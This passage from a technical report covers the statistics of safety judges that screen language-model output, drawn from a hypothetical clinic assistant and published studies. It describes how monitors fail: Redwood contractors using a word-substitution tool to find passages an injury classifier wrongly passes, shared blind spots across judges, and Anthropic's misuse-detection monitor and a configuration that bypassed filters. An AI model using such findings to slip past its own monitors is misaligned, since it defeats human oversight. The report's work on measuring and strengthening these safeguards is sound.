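The researchers then looked for the strictest threshold that would not noticeably harm the writing. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered sentences for the same story and chose the better of each pair. The researchers used these choices to estimate how often a filtered sentence would beat an unfiltered one at each possible threshold, counting ties as half a win. A win rate of 50% would mean that filtering made no difference to quality. They chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%. This threshold was about 0.002,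 and the system rejected any sentence that scored above it.

The final test used 100,033 new sentences, of which 2,447 described injuries. The researchers trained four versions of the judge, adding one more kind of adversarial example each time.

| Judge's training data | Threshold | Misses in 2,447 | False alarm rate | Quality | Unsafe sentences per 100,000 delivered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
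| Ordinary examples | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 3.0 |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 4.9 |
| Plus paraphrased attacks | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 3.4 |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2.2 |

Two misses in 2,447 make b about 0.08%, though with so few misses the true rate is very uncertain. The judges reached this rate by rejecting about a quarter of all harmless sentences, which in a block-only system would have left about a quarter of the harmless stories without a next sentence. With redrawing, readers showed almost no preference between filtered and unfiltered sentences, choosing the filtered one about 49% of the time in a direct comparison on 5,000 stories.

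The judges rejected about 25% of sentences written for randomly chosen stories, but 50–60% of all the sentences drawn during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because stories that lead naturally to an injury, like the clinic's hard prompts, need more draws than other stories. After 100 failed draws, the system produced nothing, which counted as a loss in the quality comparison. This happened with one story in which a character was recalling someone who had died in his arms.

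These difficult stories also complicate the estimate of how many injuries get through. Few of their sentences pass, so they barely affect a simple count of misses among accepted test sentences, but the live system keeps drawing until one passes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each test sentence by the average number of draws its story would need, which they estimated from 100 fresh sentences. They estimated that 2 to 5 in 100,000 delivered sentences contained injuries, compared with about 2,400 without a filter. They warned that the test had probably missed a few failures on heavily weighted stories, which would make the true rate substantially higher.

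Story writing suits a strict threshold unusually well because almost any harmless sentence can come next. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability they achieved to this, and leave open whether such strictness would work for other tasks. A medical judge might wrongly reject mainly the most useful answers. If the clinic's judge tended to reject any response that mentioned bleeding, it would pass bland answers that left out what the patient most needed to know, and redrawing would produce more answers like these.

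Adversarial training, named in the paper's title, means training the judge on failures that people have deliberately searched for. Contractors first wrote passages with injuries that the judge scored as safe. The researchers then used the language model GPT-3 to produce thousands of paraphrases. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. With this tool, they took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original judge and 26 minutes in the fully trained one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes.

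Doubling the effort an attack takes is a modest gain when the aim is to avoid even one catastrophic failure. The gain also depended on the attacker. The contractors' successes against the better-trained judges were mostly borderline cases of indirect injury, but one of the researchers, after about an hour with the tool, got the judge to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes. On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The original judge had already missed only two injuries there, because of the strict threshold.

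### Taking the first pass or the top score

Best-of-N has no threshold, but increasing N makes selection stricter because the winning score tends to rise with the number of responses drawn. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N and first-pass acceptance approach the same accuracy as the number of draws grows without limit. Under mild assumptions, however, first-pass acceptance is more accurate for the same average number of draws. Best-of-N makes all N draws even if the first response is excellent. Its practical advantages are that it uses a fixed number of draws and can make them all at once.

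Iyengar shows that as N grows, the accuracy of top-score selection converges to the judge's precision at the top of its scale, meaning the share of the highest-scoring responses that are correct. The accuracy of first-pass acceptance depends instead on the judge's average precision across all scores above the threshold.

First-pass acceptance and best-of-n can produce very different rates of unsafe answers. Suppose that, for some question to the clinic, 1% of responses appear to cite an official guideline and score above 0.99, but in 40% of those the guideline doesn't exist and the advice is dangerous. Another 89% of responses score between the threshold of 0.8 and 0.99, and only 0.2% of them are unsafe. With first-pass acceptance, about 0.6% of the answers that patients receive are unsafe. With best-of-10 the figure is 4%, and with best-of-100 it is 25%, because 100 draws have a 63% chance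 of including at least one response that scores above 0.99.

A threshold of 0.99 would be even worse for this question, since 40% of the accepted answers would be unsafe. The argument for a strict threshold depends on a concave ROC curve, which this judge does not have. Before raising N or the threshold, the clinic should have a pharmacist check a sample of the responses the judge scored highest.

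Iyengar's comparisons suggest that real judges vary a good deal. On MATH-500, which consists of competition mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many weaker judges was right 86–93% of the time. Accepting or rejecting answers based on language models' verdicts was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, picking the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single accept-or-reject verdict. On SWE-Bench Verified, picking the top-scoring answer beat every threshold Iyengar tried once there were two or more attempts. All three comparisons treat a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, which favours a method that always answers.

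### What a noisy score costs

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when the score is imperfect. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the average true quality of the delivered responses with that of an ideal answerer's. For any selection method, they prove, there are cases in which the shortfall is at least

¼√(C·ε²)

Here ε² is the mean squared error of the judge's score, which is the squared difference between the score and a response's true quality, averaged over the responses that the model would write. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how far the ideal answerer departs from the model. It is the probability that the ideal answerer gives a response divided by the probability that the model gives it, averaged over the ideal answerer's responses. C is 1 if the two behave identically, and large if the ideal answerer favours responses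 that the model rarely writes.

For an ideal answerer that behaves exactly like the clinic's model except that it never gives an unsafe answer, C is 1/(1 − p), which is 1.02 for the ordinary prompt and 20 for the hard one. The bound applies only when C is at least 16, so it covers only the hard prompt. If the judge's scores are typically off by 0.1, ε² is 0.01 and the bound is ¼√0.2, or about 0.11 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall may be smaller with a particular judge, because the bound describes the worst pattern of errors. But no selection method can guarantee a smaller shortfall from C and ε² alone, however many responses it draws.

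Best-of-N can fall well short of this standard, and large values of N make the shortfall worse. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for it has two terms. The first, roughly proportional to C/N, shrinks as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second, proportional to √(N·ε²), grows because more draws are also more likely to include a response that the judge badly overrates. A judge with a small average error can still greatly overrate one response in a thousand, and a system that picks the highest-rated of several thousand will often deliver such a response.

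The shortfall does grow this way in some constructed cases. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Leaving constants aside, an ε of 0.001 would then give a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method can if N is well chosen and the ideal answerer never favours a single response too heavily. But the right N differs from prompt to prompt, and a developer may have no way of knowing it.

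Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses rejection sampling with a sliding chance of acceptance. The algorithm scores a first batch of N responses and uses the scores to calculate a cut-off, λ. It then draws fresh responses and considers them one at a time. It rejects any that score below λ and accepts the others with probability

(score − λ)/(maximum score − λ)

If λ were 0.5 on the clinic's scale, the algorithm would always reject the first answer to the warfarin question, which scored 0.35, and would have an 86% chance of accepting the second, which scored 0.93. A separate setting, β, determines the cut-off. A larger β lowers it and keeps the output closer to what the model would ordinarily write.

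Best-of-N uses N to control both how much computing the system uses and how strongly it favors high scores. InferenceTimePessimism uses N only to control the computing and uses β to control how strongly it favors high scores. Once N is large enough, increasing it further does not make the selection more aggressive, so the guaranteed quality does not fall. With the best β, the worst-case shortfall matches the lower bound to within a constant factor, but the best β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not show this decline.

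Mukherjee and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that rejection sampling suits systems that must stay close to the model's ordinary behaviour, while best-of-N suits those that are allowed to move further from it.

The clinic's plain threshold already separates the two controls, because N has no effect on how strictly the threshold selects among the responses to a prompt. To use InferenceTimePessimism, the clinic would have to change what the algorithm does when it accepts none of its N draws, because the published version then returns one more response without checking it.

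### Calibrating the threshold to a target

A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on wrong mathematics answers from a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large version's wrong answers than of the small version's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more from the large version, about as many as expected by chance. A developer who changes the model should therefore use labelled data to reset the threshold to meet a chosen target, such as accepting 90% of correct answers.

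*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* gives a way to set the threshold with a guarantee. Its token-by-token filter intervenes when the estimated chance that the response will end safely would fall below a threshold, c. The developer chooses α, the largest share of safe responses that the filter may disturb.

If the estimates were exact, a short argument would limit this share. Among responses whose probability of ending safely drops below c at some point, fewer than c/(1 − c) end safely for each one that ends unsafely. Only a proportion p of all responses end unsafely, so the filter disturbs at most

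(c/(1 − c)) × (p/(1 − p))

of the safe ones. For the warfarin question, with p = 0.02 and c = 0.5, the limit is about 2%. For the hard prompt, it is far above 100% and therefore useless.

Real estimates contain errors, so the paper sets c from data using conformal risk control. It takes a set of safe responses and records the lowest estimate each one reached as the model wrote it. It then chooses the highest c that would have kept the proportion disturbed slightly below α. With 860 safe responses and α = 5%, for example, c may disturb at most 42. The probability of disturbing a future safe response is then at most α, however poor the estimates are.

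This guarantee assumes that the calibration responses and future safe responses are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. A new model, a change in what patients ask or a determined attacker would break the assumption. The guarantee also depends on the safety labels. In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced these labels and also assessed the final results, so any blind spot in that model would have affected both.

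More importantly for a safety layer, the guarantee covers only false alarms. If the estimates are poor, the procedure chooses a more lenient threshold and lets through more unsafe responses, with no guaranteed limit on how many.

In the experiments, the measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to α. On three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5% at α = 45%, from 76% to 93.5% at α = 85%, and from 86% to 92.5% at α = 65%. These targets allowed the filter to intervene on a large share of the safe responses, but an intervention only makes the model continue with a different token. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness was at least comparable to that of other methods. Between 6% and 8% of the filtered responses were still harmful.

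The clinic could limit b the same way, by calibrating on unsafe responses instead of safe ones. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.1%, it would need at least 999 unsafe examples, and the judge would have to catch all of them at the chosen threshold. Since about 2.9% of the clinic's responses are unsafe, it would have to label roughly 34,000 responses to collect that many.

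## Measuring the judge's error rates

The conformal guarantee from 999 unsafe examples holds only on average over the calibration sets the clinic might have collected, so the threshold from the set it did collect may miss more unsafe responses than the guarantee allows. The clinic needs about three times as many examples to claim with 95% confidence that this judge, at this threshold, misses fewer than one unsafe response in 1,000.

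### How many unsafe examples a claim needs

Suppose the clinic tests its judge on n unsafe responses and the judge catches them all. A judge with a miss rate of b would do this with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on b is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, since a judge with a higher miss rate would have had a more than 95% chance of missing at least one. Solving (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05 gives b ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that b is below 1% therefore takes about 300 unsafe examples without a miss, and showing it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

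Each miss raises the limit, to about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two. In Redwood Research's injury experiment, the fully trained judge missed 2 of 2,447 unsafe sentences, or 0.08%, so the upper limit is about 0.26%. Even with no misses the limit would have been 0.12%, so the test was too small to show that b was below 0.1%, although b may well have been that low.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good judges. If the true miss rate is 0.05%, half the target, the judge has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 examples without a miss. Allowing some misses means fewer good judges fail, but the test then requires more examples.

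| Misses allowed | Unsafe examples needed to show b < 0.1% | Chance that a judge with b = 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

These figures assume that the examples are independent. The clinic could collect 3,000 unsafe responses quickly by running its hard prompt about 3,160 times, but it would learn the miss rate only for that prompt. If b varies widely between prompts, 150 responses to each of 20 prompts are closer to a sample of 20 than to a sample of 3,000.

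The false alarm rate, a, is much easier to measure, because safe responses are plentiful and a is usually not tiny. If the judge rejects 50 of 1,000 safe responses, a is probably between 4% and 6.5%, which is precise enough for most decisions about the retry cap.

### Finding unsafe responses

Redwood's contractors had to label 100,033 sentences to find those 2,447 injuries. About 2.9% of the clinic's responses are unsafe, so its pharmacists would have to label roughly 102,000 responses to find 3,000 unsafe ones. If only one response in 10,000 were unsafe, they would have to label 30 million. Ziegler and colleagues describe a similar problem, where people can examine tens of thousands of outputs but a deployed system produces hundreds of millions.

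People can instead write unsafe examples on purpose. Of 1,584 test passages that Redwood's contractors rewrote with the word-substitution tool, 84% contained injuries, compared with 2.4% of the ordinary test sentences. But the contractors could submit a passage only if the judge gave it a low injury score, so these passages show how the judge fails under attack but can't be used to estimate its error rate on ordinary stories.

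The estimate of b is biased when an unsafe response's chance of being selected depends on the judge's verdict or on how hard the response is to recognise as unsafe. Collecting extra unsafe examples does not by itself bias the estimate, because b is calculated only from unsafe responses.

Developers easily introduce this bias because they naturally look for unsafe responses among those the judge rejected. Of the 10,000 responses to the warfarin question, the judge rejects 670 and accepts 9,330. Suppose a pharmacist reviews all 670 rejected responses and a random 1,000 of the accepted ones. She finds 180 unsafe responses among the rejected ones and, on average, about 2 among the accepted ones. Dividing 2 by 182 gives an estimated miss rate of about 1%, but the true rate is 10%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

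Weighting corrects the estimate. Each accepted response in the review stands for 9.33 accepted responses, so the 2 unsafe ones represent about 19, and 19/(180 + 19) is close to 10%. However, the weights also magnify the effect of chance. The estimate would be 5% if the pharmacist found one unsafe response among the 1,000, and 17% if she found four.

A sample of difficult cases can mislead in the other direction. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six language models about invented films, cities and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to flag answers that stated made-up facts about them. The scorer corresponds to the judge in this report, and an answer with made-up facts corresponds to an unsafe response. Crayton checked the scorer on 550 responses, deliberately including many difficult ones, and on another 288 balanced across models and prompts.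 Based on Crayton's counts, the miss rate was 34% in the first sample and 3% in the second. The difficult sample was good for discovering how the scorer fails, but using it to estimate b for the whole study would have given a figure about ten times too high.

### From the rejection rate to the unsafe rate

Because labelling is expensive, a developer may be tempted to use the judge's verdicts to estimate how often the model is unsafe. The share of responses that the judge rejects is then the apparent unsafe rate, p′. It is the same quantity as r, the rejection probability, used for a different purpose. The judge rejects unsafe responses that it catches and safe ones that it gets wrong, so

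p′ = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

Multiplying this out gives p′ = a + p(1 − a − b), and solving for p gives

p = (p′ − a)/(1 − a − b)

The denominator is Youden's index, J. Rogan and Gladen published this inversion in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the warfarin question, p′ is 0.067, so the inversion gives 0.017/0.85, or 0.02, which is the correct value.

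The inversion works much less well when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose that only one in 1,000 responses to a simpler question is unsafe. Of 10,000 responses, the judge rejects 9 unsafe ones and about 500 safe ones, so 98% of its rejections are false alarms. The apparent unsafe rate is 5.085%, about fifty times the true rate, and the estimate of p depends on the tiny difference between that figure and the 5% it would be if no responses were unsafe.

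Chance variation can easily be larger than that difference. In a sample of 2,000 responses, the clinic should expect about 102 rejections, but 90 would not be unusual. With 90, p′ is 4.5%, and the estimate of p is −0.005/0.85, or −0.6%. About four in ten such samples would give a negative estimate. If the estimate is negative, the clinic cannot distinguish p from zero, but it would be wrong to report that no response was unsafe. With 90 rejections, the clinic could say that p is probably below about 0.3%, if a really is 5%.

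A small error in the false alarm rate, a, can greatly change the estimate of p. If the rate on the warfarin question were 4% but the clinic used 5% in the formula, it would estimate p at 0.85% when the true value is 2%. Measuring the false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 180,000 safe examples, so it would be simpler to have pharmacists label a random sample of responses and count the unsafe ones.

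Crayton encountered this difficulty when attempting the correction. One follow-up prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider its answer, and another insisted that the invented thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The scorer flagged 39.7% of responses to the neutral prompt and 51.0% of responses to the insistent one, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. In the balanced sample, which had 48 responses per prompt, the scorer missed nothing under either prompt, but its false alarm rate was 4.0% for the neutral prompt and 17.9% for the insistent one. Correcting each share with the error rates for its prompt lowers the shares to 37.2% and 40.3%, a difference of about 3 points.

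Crayton used another language model's labels for all of these responses as the reference, and they gave a difference of 7 points. The correction therefore moved the estimate in the right direction but overshot. The corrected estimate's 95% interval ran from −15 to +20 points, so Crayton judged it too imprecise to use.

### Error rates that shift with the prompt and the case

The inversion needed a separate false alarm rate for each prompt because a single rate for the whole study would have hidden large differences. In Crayton's balanced sample, the scorer agreed with the reference on 266 of 288 responses (92%), but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt condition to 33.3% under another.

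Those extremes come from small samples, with 1 false alarm in 38 responses and 7 in 21. The differences among the six conditions were not statistically significant, and Crayton calculates that reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take about 292 reference-negative responses per condition.

A paired comparison provides better evidence. Crayton took 300 combinations of model and question and compared the responses to each under different prompts. According to the scorer, a prompt that merely expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced made-up facts 9.3 points more often than the neutral prompt. According to the reference, the difference was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both the scorer and the reference.

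The clinic could make this mistake when it edits its standing instructions. Suppose it tells the assistant to answer more directly, and the judge tends to treat blunt answers as dangerous. The rejection rate would rise even if the advice were as safe as before, and the clinic might undo a harmless change. To find out whether the advice had become less safe, the clinic would have to label responses to the same questions under both sets of instructions.

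Miss rates also vary between groups of people. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, with a model card describing how it was built and tested. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report from the card that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% and 10–16% respectively. An overall miss rate would have concealed this gap. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so nobody can say whether theirs perform better. A clinic whose patients write in several languages should measure b separately for each language.

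### Precision on test sets and on live traffic

Precision is the share of a judge's rejections that are correct. It equals (1 − b)p/p′, so it depends on both how common unsafe items are and how good the judge is. One example is a judge with b = 0.10 and a = 0.01.

| Unsafe share of the items judged | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

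Developers often build test sets with many unsafe items, because otherwise they would have too few to measure b. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in use. On a related problem, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports results from testing the image generator's safety system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images, but cautions that the numbers are not representative of how often such prompts arise in production.

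OpenAI's model card for its child safety classifier (2026) separates offline tests from an online evaluation and includes a section on interpreting precision in the online evaluation. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives figures from that evaluation. On images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would therefore be about 1/0.52, or 1.9, times as high, which matches OpenAI's statement that precision about doubled.

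This kind of comparison takes little work because people need to check only the images that at least one tool flags, but it cannot find abuse images that both tools miss. The new classifier's miss rate is about the same as the old one's, but the comparison can't measure either rate.

Early users of the classifier reported very different results. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images, while at invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The companies probably had different traffic, and they also measured different things. A reviewer may confirm a flag without banning the user, and high-confidence flags should be right more often than flags in general.

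### Anthropic's self-assessment and its reference standard

Anthropic has published detection rates for a judge that runs on real conversations with Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of the conversation. The assessment states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. The user has the response by then, so the assessment helps investigators find misuse but does not block the response.

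On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The apparent miss rates are therefore 22% and 6%. But these figures treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, and some of them may be wrong.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 100 harmless ones. Self-assessment then flags 78% of those 190 conversations, or about 148, which could include all 90 of the harmful ones or as few as 48. Its detection rate among the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier caught could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 100%, and the comparison doesn't measure its detection rate on the 10 that the classifier missed.

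Self-assessment might also be most likely to miss those 10. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, taught Claude to write the assessments, and that Claude inherits any blind spots Mythos Preview has. If the reference classifier has similar blind spots, the published figures cannot show them.

Other evidence suggests that self-assessment does more than copy its teacher's labels. According to the same report, when Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the removed category barely fell, and fraud detection stayed above 80%. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, both with a 1% false alarm rate.

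Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one case self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single business customer. If Anthropic had used those other methods as its reference, it would have counted these detections as false alarms.

At a 1% false alarm rate, most individual flags are likely wrong, because harmful conversations are probably rare. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day.

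None of these rates covers traffic that never reaches a judge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. If a configuration error let 1% of the clinic's responses bypass its judge, the effective miss rate would be at least 1%, even if the judge never made a mistake. The clinic should therefore also test the whole system by sending known unsafe responses through it.

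### Published accuracy of open guard models

A guard model is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Several are free to download, and a small clinic might well use one as its judge. The clinic would then need the model's error rates, a and b, which published accuracy scores often do not provide.

OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the technical report for one such family of models, describes an internal test in which the model receives several policies at once and has to classify each text under all of them. An answer counts as accurate only if it matches the reference labels for every policy. By this measure, the gpt-oss-safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. The test is demanding, since a model that was right 98% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only about 90%. But a single score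 of this kind combines misses with false alarms, so readers can't calculate either error rate from it.

Even an ordinary accuracy score on a single policy doesn't show how often a judge makes each kind of error. On a test set in which 20% of responses are unsafe, a judge with a = b = 5% is 95% accurate. So is a judge that never rejects a safe response but misses a quarter of the unsafe ones. On the warfarin question, the first judge's outgoing unsafe rate would be 0.11% and the second's 0.51%. The clinic would have to run the guard model on its own labelled responses to find out which kind of judge it had.

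### Errors in the labels

All these estimates assume the labels are right, but human labelers make mistakes too. When unsafe responses are rare, even a few wrong labels can ruin an estimate of b.

Suppose the clinic's pharmacists label 100,000 responses, of which 2,930 are unsafe, and wrongly mark 0.5% of the safe ones as unsafe. They would then mislabel 485 safe responses. The judge would correctly accept about 461 of these, but the clinic would count each one as a miss. If the judge's real miss rate were 0.1%, it would have missed only 3 unsafe responses, but the clinic would count 464 misses among the 3,415 responses labeled unsafe and estimate b at about 14%.

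A second pharmacist can fix most of this by re-reading the 464 apparent misses. But that check can only lower the estimate, because it leaves out unsafe responses that both the judge and the first pharmacist marked safe. If the judge missed 100 of 1,000 unsafe responses and the first pharmacist overlooked the same 100, the measured miss rate would be zero. To find such cases, someone would have to re-read a random sample of the responses that both had passed.

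Checking that labellers agree does little to catch mistakes they share. Crayton's two reference models agreed on 94 of the 96 responses they both labelled, but Crayton treats neither model's labels as ground truth.

Two contractors labelled each passage that other Redwood contractors had rewritten with the tool, and a third broke ties. Among the ordinary test sentences, the judge accepted about 74,000 labelled harmless and only two labelled injurious. This implies that very few plainly harmless sentences ended up labelled injurious, either because the contractors almost never made that mistake or because someone corrected it afterwards.

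The opposite error is harder to rule out. If the contractors had overlooked an injury in one of every 10,000 sentences that the judge accepted, the judge would have missed about seven more injuries than were counted. The miss rate would then be 9 in 2,454, or 0.37%, more than four times the published figure.

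## Combining several judges by vote or in stages

A developer who cannot build a better judge can combine several judges. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and, even more, on how often the judges miss the same unsafe responses.

### Voting formulas for independent judges

Makers of aircraft parts and luxury garments sometimes have several inspectors examine the same item, without telling any of them what the others decided. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, work out how the inspectors' errors combine. Suppose m judges have false alarm rates a₁ to aₘ and miss rates b₁ to bₘ, and each errs independently of the others. If a response passes only when all of them accept it, the group's error rates are

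a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₘ)

b = b₁b₂…bₘ

If any one judge can reject a response, the group misses an unsafe response only when every judge misses it, but a single false alarm rejects a safe one. Each added judge therefore lowers the miss rate b and raises the false-alarm rate a.

If the rule requires only q acceptances, b is the total probability of every combination in which at least q judges miss. For a majority of three judges,

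b = b₁b₂(1 − b₃) + b₁b₃(1 − b₂) + b₂b₃(1 − b₁) + b₁b₂b₃

Putting 1 − aᵢ in place of each bᵢ gives the probability that the majority accepts a safe response, which is 1 − a.

Suppose the clinic has three independent judges, each with a = 5% and b = 10%, and 1% of its requests are hard, as before.

| Rule | a | b | No answer, N = 1 | No answer, N = 3 | Leaks, N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 0.46% |
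| Majority of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| All three must accept | 14.3% | 0.1% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 0.005% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of error. Unanimity reduces misses far more, but it nearly triples the false alarm rate.

Maisano and colleagues favour majority voting. They imagine five inspectors at a fashion house, from an expert to a nervous beginner, and calculate how each inspector's errors would affect decisions on whole lots. In their moderate scenario, the inspectors' false alarm rates run from 6% to 30% and their miss rates from 5.5% to 44.5%. A majority vote still gives nearly the same lot decisions as a perfect inspector. Requiring unanimous approval rejects far too many good lots because, by the formula, at least one of the five would object to 66% of the good garments at those rates, while a majority would object to only 4%. They consider unanimity reasonable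 only when inspectors rarely err and the buyer wants extreme caution.

Redrawing makes unanimity practical, as it does a stricter threshold. Unanimity would leave 16.8% of the clinic's patients without an answer after a single draw, but leaves 1.3% after three. With three draws, the leak probability is about a ninetieth of what it is with one judge.

Each independent judge that accepts a response multiplies the odds that it is safe by 9.5, so three acceptances multiply them by 857. Drawing a second response does not have this effect. On the hard prompt, where two thirds of the answers delivered after retries were unsafe, requiring all three judges to accept would reduce that share to about 2%.

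### Misses with a common cause

These figures all assume that errors are independent. Maisano and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold even among inspectors who never speak to each other, if they tend to misjudge the same kind of flaw.

Suppose that three judges each miss 10% of unsafe responses, and that 30% of each judge's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a drug interaction that none of them can recognize. The shared cause makes all three miss the same 3% of unsafe responses, and chance overlap among their other misses adds about 0.04%. The total is about thirty times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent, and adding more judges with the same gap could not bring it below 3%. Reliability engineers use a similar calculation, the beta-factor model, for backup equipment that can fail all at once.

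| Rule, with 30% of misses shared | b | Leaks, N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 4.4% | 0.21% |
| All three must accept | 3.0% | 0.15% |

With independent judges, requiring a unanimous vote let through about 1/26 as many unsafe responses as requiring a majority. Here it lets through nearly three quarters as many, and it still rejects about twenty times as many safe responses. Requiring unanimity is worth the extra draws only if the judges tend to miss different unsafe responses.

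An average of 30% can also hide prompts on which the judges all miss the same bad answers. Three judges trained at about the same time as the clinic's language model would probably all accept the outdated dose that the model recommends on the hard prompt, and might well reject the new one. On that prompt b would be close to 100% under any voting rule, and nearly every patient who asked would get dangerous advice that all three judges had approved. Giving one judge the current guidance would help more than adding any number of judges without it.

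### How often real judges err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the most common answer among 100 people.

On the main set of 1,000 pairs, all nine models were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. On another set, the best model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel.

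Kohli summarises this with an effective number of votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide, the panel is worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

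Some of these shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. If all nine models side with a large minority of readers, they all count as wrong. But the effective number of votes was also about 2 on RewardBench, a test set for judges.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses to each prompt, including safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet their errors on the safety pairs had a correlation of 0.60. The three were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. On RewardBench they were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

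Using judges from different companies does not guarantee different errors. On RewardBench, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07. On the safety pairs, the most accurate panel combined six leading models with five small ones and was right 71.3% of the time. On RewardBench, however, the three leading models alone were right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixture.

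A correlation can be turned into a miss rate for two judges who must both accept:

b = b₁b₂ + ρ√(b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂))

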